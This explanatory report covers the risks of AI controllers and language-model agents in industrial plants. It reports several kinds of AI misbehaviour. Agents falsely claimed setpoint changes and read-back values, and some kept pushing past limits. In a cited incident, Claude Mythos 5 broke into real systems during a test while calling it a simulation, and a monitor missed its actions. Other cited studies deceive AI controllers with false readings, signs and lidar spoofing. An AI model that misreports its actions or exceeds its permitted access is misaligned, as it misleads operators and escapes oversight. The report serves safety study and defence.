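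Tests under normal conditions can miss failures caused by inaccurate estimates of demand. In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026), researchers trained controllers for a simulated power grid, then made demand more variable without retraining them. When the controllers were given the true demand, 98% of runs lasted the full 3,000 steps. This fell to 96% when they were given an estimate corrected by measurements, and to 90% when the estimate was uncorrected. Under the original conditions, the quality of the estimate had made almost no difference to survival.

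A learned controller can cope with change better than a conventional one. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) simulates a home whose owner began leaving 2.6 hours earlier, returning 5 hours later and driving about three times as far. Under a conventional optimiser, the car left without enough charge 14 times a year, up from 5. With a perfect forecast, the study's proposed learned controller, designed to tolerate such changes, left the car short of charge on at most one day.

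Equipment can also drift from the conditions the controller was trained on, so slowly that no single day looks unusual. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes how temperature, radiation damage and mechanical settling change a particle accelerator while its simulator stays the same. Pumps also wear and pipes clog over time. An engineer can correct a PID loop for this by adjusting three constants. Retraining a neural network may change its behaviour everywhere, including in situations it used to handle well, so engineers have to test it again.

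An AI controller may tolerate ageing equipment better if it adds a correction to a conventional controller's command. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this design on a simulated hydroelectric pumping plant, varying the assumed severity of wear by up to 30% without retraining. Under stressful operation, an index of wear rose by at most 13% with the learned correction and 20% with the conventional controller alone.

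### A simulator that differs from the plant

A controller trained in a simulator learns any errors the simulator contains. Engineers tune a PID loop on the real equipment, which corrects some of the errors in their calculations. Conventional controllers that plan with a model of the plant are also vulnerable, because errors in the model can lead to bad commands.

Models of valves, motors and other actuators are a common weak point. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) tested a learned controller for a boat that collects floating waste, in 210 simulated trials and 210 matching trials on the water. The trials covered 14 conditions in each setting, which made 28 sets. The boat reached every goal in 23 of them. In four of the other five sets, the actuators behaved differently from those in training, and the boat failed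 both in simulation and on the water. The remaining set had a single missed approach.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) reports a similar gap for a learned controller on a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine for fusion experiments. The controller tracked its targets noticeably better in simulation than on the machine. The simulated actuators responded without delay, and the simulated measurements were smoother. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports a larger gap. Agents trained in simulation did well in the simulator but scored below 0.03 on the physical test system, on a scale that compares agents with human performance.

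A poor simulation result can also be too pessimistic. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes an agent that used 29% more energy in simulation than an ideal model-based controller. In the real building, it kept temperatures 68% closer to target than the best rule-based controller over two months, without using more energy. The review also cites an earlier survey in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings tested a controller in a real building. Most of what researchers know about these controllers therefore comes from simulators.

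*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compares two controllers that each adjusted a heat pump's thermostat for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. The reinforcement-learning controller learned from the house's past data instead of a detailed simulator. It cut energy use by 20.9% compared with a constant setpoint, and the conventional model-based controller cut it by 18.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. The reinforcement-learning controller also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. Mulayim and colleagues list mismatches between the model and the real system among its difficulties. The harm in this house was minor, but a similar error in controlling a reactor's cooling could be serious.

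### A reward that leaves out a hazard

A reinforcement-learning system has no goal apart from its reward. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) gives a typical reward, for a set of industrial air compressors:

R = −(energy cost + pressure penalty + switching penalty).

The agent is rewarded for using little electricity, keeping the pressure in range and not switching machines on and off too often. If a compressor's bearings overheat, the reward formula gives the agent no reason to spare that machine unless the heat also affects one of those three factors.

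*Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (Monsia, Young and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can matter when a controller's reward omits a risk. The researchers trained neural networks to inject chlorine at five points in a simulated drinking-water network, using chlorine readings from 17 places and two flow readings. The reward covered chlorine levels outside the permitted range, uneven levels across the network, abrupt changes in dose, and the amount of chlorine used. It left out the risk of infection, which depended on random contamination events. The researchers measured that risk after training, in a three-day test.

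Two of the controllers learned to inject almost no chlorine. One of them, trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method, beat the researchers' preferred controller on all four parts of the reward. But its infection-risk score was 5.16, compared with 3.63 for the preferred controller. An engineer who looked only at the reward would have chosen the controller that protected people less. Monsia and colleagues think the two controllers collapsed because the combined reward was noisy, so leaving infection risk out of the reward may not have caused the behaviour, but it did mean that the problem could not be detected from the reward. The researchers had already penalised too little chlorine five times as heavily as too much, because agents kept settling on almost none.

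Adding the missing hazard to the reward can help. In the simulations of the hydroelectric pumping plant, a controller whose reward included wear scored better on the wear index than a learned controller whose reward did not, by about 20% in normal operation and about 48% under stress. But designers can only add hazards they have thought of and can measure.

A reward can also encourage an AI to run equipment close to a limit. Suppose the tank's designers reward the AI for storing as much liquid as possible and penalize it only if the tank overflows. In a simulator with perfect sensors and valves, the best policy might hold the level at 3.9 m. If the real inlet valve then stuck fully open, the tank would overflow in about one minute instead of ten. The AI would have used up the safety margin because the simulator never included the faults that the margin protects against.

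Averages can hide such dangers. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) compared the average cost and worst-case risk of controllers managing the water supply of 20 buildings over a year. The researchers concluded that purely learned control was not safe enough. A conventional controller with an accurate demand forecast had the lowest risk but used a relatively large amount of energy. Reducing the learned part's influence in a combined controller made violations less likely but raised costs considerably.

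A PID loop holds the setpoint an engineer has chosen and doesn't search for shortcuts, so the engineer decides how much margin to leave. Conventional optimisers push towards limits, but they usually treat those limits as explicit constraints that an engineer can read and change.

### A faulty sensor

If the tank's level sensor sticks at 2.9 m while the setpoint is 3.0 m, a PID loop registers a constant 0.1 m error. Its integral term keeps growing, so the controller, correctly following its formula, keeps opening the inlet valve until the tank overflows.

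Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when automation relies on one faulty sensor. The software, called MCAS, was conventional code with fixed rules, not AI. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when the wings appeared to meet the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor that supplied MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, read about 21 degrees too high, according to the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose. The pilots used switches to move it back, but the reading was still false, so MCAS lowered the nose again about five seconds later. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.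 In March 2019, a false reading from the same type of sensor set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died. Boeing later changed the software to compare both sensors, stay inactive if they disagree, and act only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

Anyone reviewing the MCAS design could see that it depended on one sensor. A neural network may take in hundreds of readings, which could help it cope when a sensor fails. But it may also have learned to rely almost entirely on one reading. This isn't obvious from the network's weights, so engineers have to test for it by feeding the network false readings.

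Some processes tolerate bad sensors. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated ventilation in 20 zones for 30 days. The controller used a simple rule, not a learned system, to increase ventilation when carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. With eight times the normal sensor drift, 7% of its decisions differed from those of a controller that knew the true levels, but air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed. Air in a room changes slowly, so an occasional wrong decision does little damage. At normal drift, smoothing the sensor readings raised the share of wrong decisions from 2.6% to 6.3%.

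Missing readings may be easier to handle than false ones, because software can detect the gap. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) tested a learned model that predicts conditions in a treatment plant. Removing recent readings of four chemicals increased its prediction errors by at most 9.6%. The model only advises operators, so the test doesn't show how a controller would behave without those readings.

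### Wrong conclusions from sensor data

Learned software can also misinterpret what its sensors record. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a neural network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. The network had to recognise anyone within 30 metres with high confidence in at least 90% of camera frames. It was 99% reliable in 100 ordinary scenarios, but failed to meet this requirement in 31 of 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. It gave no error signal in any of those 31, and in two of them it confidently classified the pedestrian as another object.

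A neural network's wrong answer has the same format as a right one, so the rest of the system may not reject it. By contrast, a conventional sensor with a broken wire often produces a signal outside its normal range, which can set off an alarm.

The Cruise crash in San Francisco involved several misjudgements of this kind. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs it from two reports Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The times below are in seconds from the moment the driverless car hit the pedestrian.

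| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The car predicts that the pedestrian will cross its lane. It keeps accelerating. |
| −2.9 | A human-driven car in the next lane hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph (35 km/h). |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the driverless car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead. |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering. |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). |
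| 1.78 | The car stops with the pedestrian underneath. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging the pedestrian at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes the software bring the car gradually to a halt. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest. |

The car accelerated towards the crosswalk because a learned model predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way. The software then had enough information to predict the first collision but did not account for it. Exponent calculated that the car would not have touched the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as they entered its lane.

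Exponent found no hardware or software component that had stopped working as built. The defect described in Cruise's recall was that the software chose the wrong response. The car's own body contributed to the mistake by blocking much of the pedestrian from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

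The car pulled over as a safety measure, but it did so based on the same misjudgement of the crash. It began to pull over a twentieth of a second after stopping, and was already moving when remote staff connected, within five seconds of the impact. It could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) if the trapped pedestrian had not caused a wheel to slip. Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from remote staff before it moved again. The car had lost track of a pedestrian at the moment of a collision, which was a reason to wait, even though a car that always waits could block traffic or be hit by another vehicle.

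The tank's safety trip would avoid this dependence because it has a separate sensor. Its task is also simpler, since a level switch only has to detect liquid at a certain height, while Cruise's software had to identify the type of crash before it could choose a safe response.

### Delays and overcorrection

A controller that acts on old information may correct an error that no longer exists. Suppose the tank's level readings arrive two minutes late, and the controller opens the inlet fully whenever the reading is below 3.0 m and closes it otherwise. With the inlet open, the level rises 1.6 mm per second, so it has reached 3.19 m by the time the reading shows 3.0 m. The controller then closes the inlet, and the level falls to 2.95 m before the reading drops below 3.0 m and the inlet reopens. The level keeps swinging between these two values. With a delay of ten and a half minutes, the first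 swing would overflow the tank.

Actuators can cause the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) describes this as a process whose next state depends on its present state and on a command given some steps earlier. A controller trained without the delay learns the wrong link between its commands and their effects. Ageing can also add delay later. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) shows how a slower actuator can make a working control loop amplify the errors it is meant to correct.

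*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (Wafi, 2026) compares a learned controller with PID and another conventional method on a simulated process with a sticking valve. The simulations date from a 2024 conference paper. The learned controller trained without delay, and Wafi then added delays of 5 to 300 seconds. The learned controller worked with delays of up to about 20 seconds and did worse beyond that. The conventional controllers also got worse and became unstable at 300 seconds.

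For a conventional linear controller on a stable process, Wafi derives a limit on how far the real delay may differ from the expected one before stability is no longer guaranteed. The limit shrinks as the control loop reacts faster. The formula doesn't apply directly to a neural network, so the learned controller was harder to analyse. A known delay is easier to handle. Wafi added a Smith predictor, which uses a model of the process to estimate what the output would be without the delay, and this greatly reduced the problem in the cases tested.

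Physical tests show why researchers need to account for delay. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Action* (2025), an agent used a motor to suppress vibrations caused by flowing fluid. When the researchers assumed that the motor responded instantly, the vibrations fell only to about 80% of their uncontrolled size. They then studied the motor's delay and a way to include it in the design.

### Compensation that hides a fault

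A good controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If the tank starts to leak 0.01 m³ per second, the controller raises the inflow from 0.02 to 0.03 m³ per second, and the level stays at 3.0 m. The display looks normal while 36 m³ of hazardous liquid escapes every hour. The controller can compensate for a leak of up to 0.08 m³ per second. If the leak grows beyond that, the valve is already fully open and the level starts to fall, so a fault that grew over weeks may look sudden.

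PID loops also hide faults in this way. Saad Saoud cites research on heating and ventilation in which the control loop masked sensor errors. But a PID loop usually adjusts one actuator, so an engineer can spot the fault by noticing that a valve is open further than it used to be. A learned controller can spread the correction over many actuators, each of which moves only slightly.

Some researchers train controllers to compensate for faults. In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026), a floating robot with eight thrusters had to reach a target and stay within 5 cm of it. During training, up to four thrusters lost power, stopped working or stuck open, and the robot learned to adapt without a sensor to report the faults. The waste-collecting boat could also adapt to weakened thrusters, reaching 14 of 15 goals on the water when they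 were half as effective as normal.

This is useful for a robot that has to finish a job or get home. At a chemical plant, it could delay a repair until the controller can no longer compensate. Operators can look for hidden faults by comparing the controller's commands with past commands under similar conditions. At the leaking tank, the level would look normal, but the inflow would be 50% higher than before.

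## What happens when a language-model agent operates a plant?

A language-model agent can operate real equipment well enough to reach simple targets, but it may also report actions it never took. The best evidence comes from *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026), a study in South Korea that let agents change setpoints on an air-handling plant. The agents reached the target range in 12 of 14 runs. Software between the agents and the equipment rejected 25 of their 61 commands, and in at least four runs the agents reported setpoint changes they had not made.

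### An air-handling plant in Daejeon

The plant belongs to the Korea Institute of Energy Research and supplies a test chamber with very dry air, like the air in an industrial dry room. A wheel of moisture-absorbing material dries the air, and other machines cool, heat or humidify it. The equipment is commercial, a PLC runs it, and several research groups use it every day. The main risks are probably to experiments and equipment, so this test was less dangerous than one on a chemical reactor would be.

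Each run had one of two goals. In the dew-point task, the agent had to make the air leaving the chamber slightly moister, raising its dew point from below −24°C to between −24°C and −21°C. In the temperature task, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6°C, give or take 0.3°C. The agent could change only one setpoint in each run. Joo and Kim told it the goal but not which setpoint it could change or by how much, so it had to learn this from refused commands.

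The agent had either a long description of the plant in its prompt or tools for looking up facts about it. Every ten minutes, a program prompted the agent to continue. A run ended when the agent declared the task complete, time ran out, five commands in a row were refused, or one of the plant's safety rules stopped it. The program then restored the original setpoint.

Most runs used GLM-5.2, a model with about 750 billion parameters that anyone can download. Plants that keep their data on site need a model they can download and run on their own computers. A closed model, gpt-5.6-sol, also did the dew-point task.

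### The checks between the agent and the PLC

Every command passed through a safety layer, a piece of fixed code that was the same in all runs. It checked each command in this order:

1. Is the setpoint on the list allowed for this run?
2. Is the new value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person changed anything on the plant recently?
4. Does the change obey the plant's usual rules for automated changes? These rules set absolute limits, a maximum step, limits on the total change per hour and overall, and a minimum wait between changes.

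If a command passed, the layer wrote the new setpoint and read it back to confirm the change. It recorded every command, including those it refused. The third check gives priority to a person who has just stepped in, but nobody stepped in during the runs.

The limit on total change matters because an agent can make a large change in small steps. Suppose the same layer protected the tank, with a maximum step of 0.2 m. It would block a single command to raise the level setpoint from 3.0 m to 3.4 m, but without a limit on total change, the agent could reach 3.4 m with two permitted commands.

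### What the agents did

All eight dew-point runs succeeded, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. Four of the six temperature runs succeeded after about an hour. The other two started with the chamber still warm from other people's experiments. In one, the agent issued no commands for three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes because of repeated refusals, so neither run shows whether the target could be reached.

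No setpoint changed during the runs except through the safety layer. The layer refused commands for three reasons:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| The run did not allow changes to that setpoint | 15 |
| The total change would have been too large | 9 |
| The single step was too large | 1 |

Most of these refusals don't show that the agents were reckless. The agents had to guess which setpoint they could change, and 11 of their 15 wrong guesses were the chilled-water setpoint. The plant's guidance recommends adjusting that setpoint together with the supply-air temperature, so a human engineer might have tried the same change.

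The nine commands that exceeded the total limit are more worrying. In one temperature run, the agent reached the limit and kept asking for more until five refusals in a row ended the run. The limit allowed the chamber to warm by about 0.5°C, which was enough to enter the target range but less than the 0.6°C the agent had been asked for. Without the safety layer, the refused commands would have gone to the controller.

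An ordinary control loop could probably have done either task once an engineer had set it up, but the agents used a description of the plant and a goal in plain language to work out which setpoint to change.

### Reports of changes that never happened

In one temperature run, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes. During that time, it reported five setpoint changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. Twice it saw that the setpoint had not changed and attributed the difference to the plant.

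Joo and Kim also had two language models compare the agents' factual claims with the evidence available when the agents made them. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, between 24% and 68% of the claims in a run lacked support. Many of these came from turns in which the agent used no tools. With gpt-5.6-sol, which read data from the plant in every turn, 4% to 19% of claims lacked support. An unsupported claim may still be true, for example if the agent was repeating an earlier reading. The main judge was gpt-5.6-sol, which could have favoured its own answers, but the second judge's scores closely followed the same pattern.

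A language-model agent can report a command that it never sent, which can mislead an operator even when every sensor and screen is working. Conventional controllers don't have this problem because they don't write descriptions of their actions. A PID loop, for example, sends a number to a valve, and the plant's software can record that number. A stuck sensor or malware like Stuxnet can still mislead the operators of a conventional plant.

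Suppose the tank is just over ten minutes from overflowing, and an operator tells an agent to cut the inflow. The agent sends no command but replies that it has cut the inflow and read back the new value. An operator who trusts the reply will lose part of those ten minutes. If the operator asks why the level is still rising, the agent may blame the level sensor and send a technician to the wrong device. The false report could also mislead the next shift, or another agent that bases its plans on it.

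Joo and Kim conclude that an agent should act only through a safety layer that does not depend on it, and that the layer's log should be the official record. In two of the dew-point runs, they also tried to reduce unsupported claims by putting current readings in every prompt and asking again when the agent answered without using a tool. The share of unsupported claims was 31% to 38% in these runs and 47% to 59% in similar runs without the changes. The modified runs were also shorter, so the comparison is rough.

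### When agents invent results

False reports by agents are common outside industrial settings too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding-agent sessions, in which about 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour involved inaccurate self-reporting.

Agents are more likely to invent a result when they aren't told that a tool has failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions, agents responded to a failure by stating a value they didn't have or making up a reason for withholding one. They reported the failure honestly when the tool's response clearly signalled it.

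*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that when a request visibly failed, agents that retried it at least three times invented an answer in 7% of cases, compared with about 21% for agents that retried once or not at all. Incomplete data was particularly dangerous because it arrived as a normal response, so agents had no reason to retry.

In a plant, an agent could mistake an hour-old level reading or a table with missing rows for a normal answer. Engineers can reduce this risk without changing the model by making the plant's software return an explicit error instead of doubtful data. Explicit errors would not have prevented the false reports during the three hours in Daejeon, because the agent reported changes without sending any command that could have failed.

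Using another language model to check the agent's report may not help much. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that language-model judges treated an agent's confident wording as evidence that it had finished the job. In a test where agents gave no closing message, the best judge scored 0.54 at telling success from failure, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking the agent's actions worked much better. In simulated customer-service tasks, the rate of false success was 3% where an independent process could verify the actions and 44% to 52% where none could, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

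Fixed software can also block invented results before anyone reads them. *APEXA* (2026) describes an agent that analyses data at the Advanced Photon Source, a US X-ray research facility. A software guard blocks the display of any result that did not come from a tool call that ran. A guard like this would probably have withheld the four invented read-back values in Daejeon.

### Recovering from faults in simulation

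A PID loop keeps the same setpoint when equipment fails, even if the plant can no longer reach it. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could choose a better one. They simulated a chemical reactor with three PID loops controlling its inflow, level and temperature, and introduced three faults.

Monitoring software identified the fault. One agent then chose a safer operating state, and another proposed setpoints to reach it. A simulator tested the proposal, and fixed rules checked the result against the plant's limits. If the proposal failed, the agents received the reason and tried again. After too many failed attempts, a conventional fallback took over.

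The table shows how often the agents found an acceptable plan. Every use of the fallback counts as a failure, even if the reactor stayed safe.

| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fouled cooling surface | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Total | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

An agent can correct some faults that a control loop cannot. As the cooling surface fouled and became less effective, the temperature loop opened the cooling valve fully, but the reactor kept getting hotter. The agents reduced the inflow, so the reaction produced less heat and the temperature recovered, but production fell. The temperature loop could not have reduced the inflow because it controlled only the cooling valve.

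Vyas and colleagues also simulated a unit that mixes liquids from several tanks. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in every run, while GPT-4o-mini failed in nine, all with a weakened pump or a faulty sensor. GPT-4o-mini always switched on the equipment that the plan required, but in runs with the weakened pump it often switched on the main pump as well, which the plan did not allow.

Runs took 33 to 52 seconds on average, depending on the model and the plant. In 52 seconds, the tank's level could rise by about 8 cm. That delay is acceptable when the level is at 3.0 m but too long at 3.95 m, so the tank would still need its safety trip.

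The agents had some advantages in this experiment. The monitoring software identified the fault for them, and the simulator already contained a model of it. On a real plant, a simulator cannot properly test a response to a fault that nobody has modelled. Vyas and colleagues did not compare the agents with a conventional recovery program, so the results don't show that a language model was necessary. However, both models were small and are now old, so a current model might do better.

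Agents can also retune a controller instead of choosing its setpoints. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a production line that pulls a thin sheet of material over rollers. The agents' changes reduced errors in the sheet's tension by 56% in one test and by 82% in another, where the line suddenly sped up. The retuned controllers also performed better than a conventional model-based controller.

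Each change had to pass a test in a simulator before the agents could apply it to the "real" line, which was a second simulation. Li and colleagues deliberately made the test simulator inaccurate, for example by setting the friction a third too low. The agents still improved the controller, but a change that passes in an inaccurate simulator could fail on real equipment. The test therefore included a margin for the simulator's errors.

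Mistakes on real hardware can be permanent. The security company Forescout reported in September 2026 that an AI-assisted test had permanently disabled a PLC.

### Mistaking a real system for a simulation

The agents in Daejeon asked for changes beyond their permission, but they kept to the plant they were supposed to operate. Other agents have gone much further, though not in an industrial plant. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

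In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve secret information from a fictional company. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as part of a simulation.

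Anthropic later showed the model's tool outputs, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning because the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing its task.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with different evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real changed what the model wrote but had little effect on its actions. When a message stated outright that the target was a live host on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Reminding the model to stay within its task stopped it immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder came last,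 but in 40% if the model had taken three more turns since then.

Developers would probably train and test a plant agent mostly on simulators. Anthropic suggests that training largely in simulated environments may bias models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. A good plant simulator could add to the confusion, since its readings and alarms are meant to look like the real plant's. An agent that mistook a real tank for a simulated one might open the inlet fully just to see how fast the level rose.

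A reinforcement-learning controller like the one at Yokkaichi also learns in a simulator, but it doesn't reason about whether the plant is real, so it can't conclude that a risk is acceptable because the plant is simulated.

Engineers could state in every prompt whether the plant is real, but the safety limits should be the same in both cases. They could also give the agent a clear way to give up. In another of the incidents, an internal research model attacked unrelated systems after its target had shut down. When Anthropic replayed the incident with an added command for ending an impossible task, the model gave up within four turns every time.

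The Mythos 5 incident also shows why a monitor should not rely on an agent's own explanation. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, flagged only about 1% of the actions in that incident, but about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

These tests differed from plant work in that the models had instructions to carry out a cyberattack and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. However, the models correctly believed that this version was a simulation, so the rates may not apply to real systems.

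In an opinion article in POWER, Leo Simonovich, head of industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, urged infrastructure operators to treat these incidents and similar ones at OpenAI as near misses. His article concerns AI agents that break into a plant from outside. An agent installed to run a plant's equipment would already have some of the access an intruder needs.

### Is it worth using agents at all?

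The main argument for agents is that they can handle work nobody has programmed in advance. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) argues that conventional automation is too rigid for factories whose products and equipment often change. Engineers have to reconfigure it by hand, and their expertise is scarce and expensive. Xia's prototypes automated much of this work, but Xia accepts that people still need to intervene in safety-critical conditions.

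Agents can also use written knowledge of a plant. Joo and Kim gave four models nine problems from the Daejeon plant's records, each with a tempting wrong answer. The models avoided that answer in 80% of trials when their prompt included a description of the plant, and in 61% when they had only the names, units and status of the readings. With the description, a model small enough to run on modest hardware scored higher than the largest model did without it.

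However, the models rarely searched for information outside the prompt. When Joo and Kim made the plant's operating journal available only through a search tool, the models used the tool in just 4 of 80 attempts to diagnose a fault. An agent could therefore repeat an old mistake even though the operators had written down how to avoid it.

Laboratories have found ways to use agents on real equipment without relying on the agents' judgement for safety. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that runs a machine for coating mirrors with thin layers of material. The machine's existing control software applies the same interlocks to the agent as to human operators. Separate measurements determine whether the coating is good, and the agent cannot alter them or choose which ones count. The researchers have not tested the protections against deliberate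 attempts to break them.

In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026), an agent writes programs for an apparatus that traps ions (electrically charged atoms). A separate filter must authorise each of the agent's requests before it reaches the hardware. The designers assumed that the agent might make dangerous mistakes or be misled by text in a log, so the filter does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

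The case for agents is strongest when the work changes often, the process is slow and mistakes have minor consequences, as in these laboratories. It is much weaker for a job such as holding the tank's level, which a PID loop already does in a fraction of the time an agent needs and without the risk of falsely reporting that it has closed a valve.

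## Can someone cause physical harm by deceiving the AI?

Yes, this has worked, at least in tests. Researchers have used a calendar invitation to make a home assistant switch on a boiler, and a printed sign to make a robotic vehicle's AI choose to drive at an obstacle. In both cases, they deceived an AI that controlled equipment. People often confuse this with attacks in which the attacker uses AI as a tool and the target may have no AI at all.

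In January 2026, an unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude to attack the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. Claude did much of the technical work, according to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a gateway to the industrial systems, which the attacker had not asked it to look for. Attempts to guess the gateway's password failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control systems. The attacker then turned to stealing data, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

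A US government advisory of 19 August 2026 describes a similar threat. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the United States. The agencies think the attackers are probably studying these sites to disrupt them later, and list tampering with interlocks and emergency shutdown systems among the possible results. They mainly advise installing security updates, taking the controllers off the internet and strengthening access controls.

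Those measures give less protection against someone who deceives a plant's own AI, because the harmful command then comes from the AI, which has permission to send it. The deception can come through a sensor, a file of past readings or a message that the AI is supposed to read.

### False sensor readings

An attacker can mislead a controller as a faulty sensor does, but can also choose the false value and when to send it. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) compared two ways of falsifying the voltage readings supplied to a learned power-grid controller. It counted a violation whenever a voltage was more than 5% above or below normal. The first method cut the controller's average reward by 228% and the second by 181%, but the second caused substantially more violations, so the reward was a poor guide to physical danger, as in the chlorine experiments.

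Network monitoring may miss false readings, because they can come from a genuine sensor, over the usual connection and in the usual format. The main defence is to check whether the readings agree with each other and with the physics of the process. If the tank's flow meters show 0.10 m³/s coming in and 0.02 m³/s going out, the level has to rise by 1.6 mm per second. A level reading that stays at 3.0 m means at least one of the three instruments is wrong.

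An attacker who could also change the inflow reading to 0.02 m³/s would make all three readings agree while the tank filled. The tank's safety trip would still work, provided the attacker had not compromised its separate sensor. On a power grid, false data can distort the estimate of the grid's state while still following plausible patterns, according to *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026).

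The defence in the voltage study is adversarial training, which means training the controller on deliberately altered readings. This can make a controller more tolerant of similar alterations, but it doesn't guarantee protection against other kinds.

### Objects that mislead cameras and laser scanners

An attacker can also change what is in front of a sensor instead of tampering with the sensor itself. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on simulated drone software that uses a vision-language model, an AI that interprets images and text together. The software had to find a city police patrol car in a scene with an unmarked police car and a black civilian sports car. At first it accepted neither, but after the researchers added police lettering to the sports car, it identified that car as the patrol car. Attacks on this software succeeded in up to 95.5% of trials.

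An attacker can fool a car's lidar, or laser sensor, with mirror-like surfaces or lasers. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that mirror-like surfaces can hide real objects from a lidar or create phantom ones. In a driving simulator, this made Autoware, a software system for driverless cars, behave hazardously. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used lasers instead in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, and designed equipment that could track and aim at the lidar on a moving vehicle.

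In all these cases the sensor works properly and sends exactly what it recorded. Encryption can stop someone from altering an image on its way to the computer, but it can't stop them from repainting the car before the camera records it.

The usual defence is to combine several types of sensor, so that a false object in one sensor's data conflicts with data from the others. How well this works depends on which sensor the software gives the most weight. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes how, when lidar has the most influence, a phantom object can make the car brake and a hidden one can lead to a collision. If the car stops whenever any one sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker can stop it with a phantom, but if it stops only when the sensors agree, the attacker needs to hide a real obstacle from just one of them.

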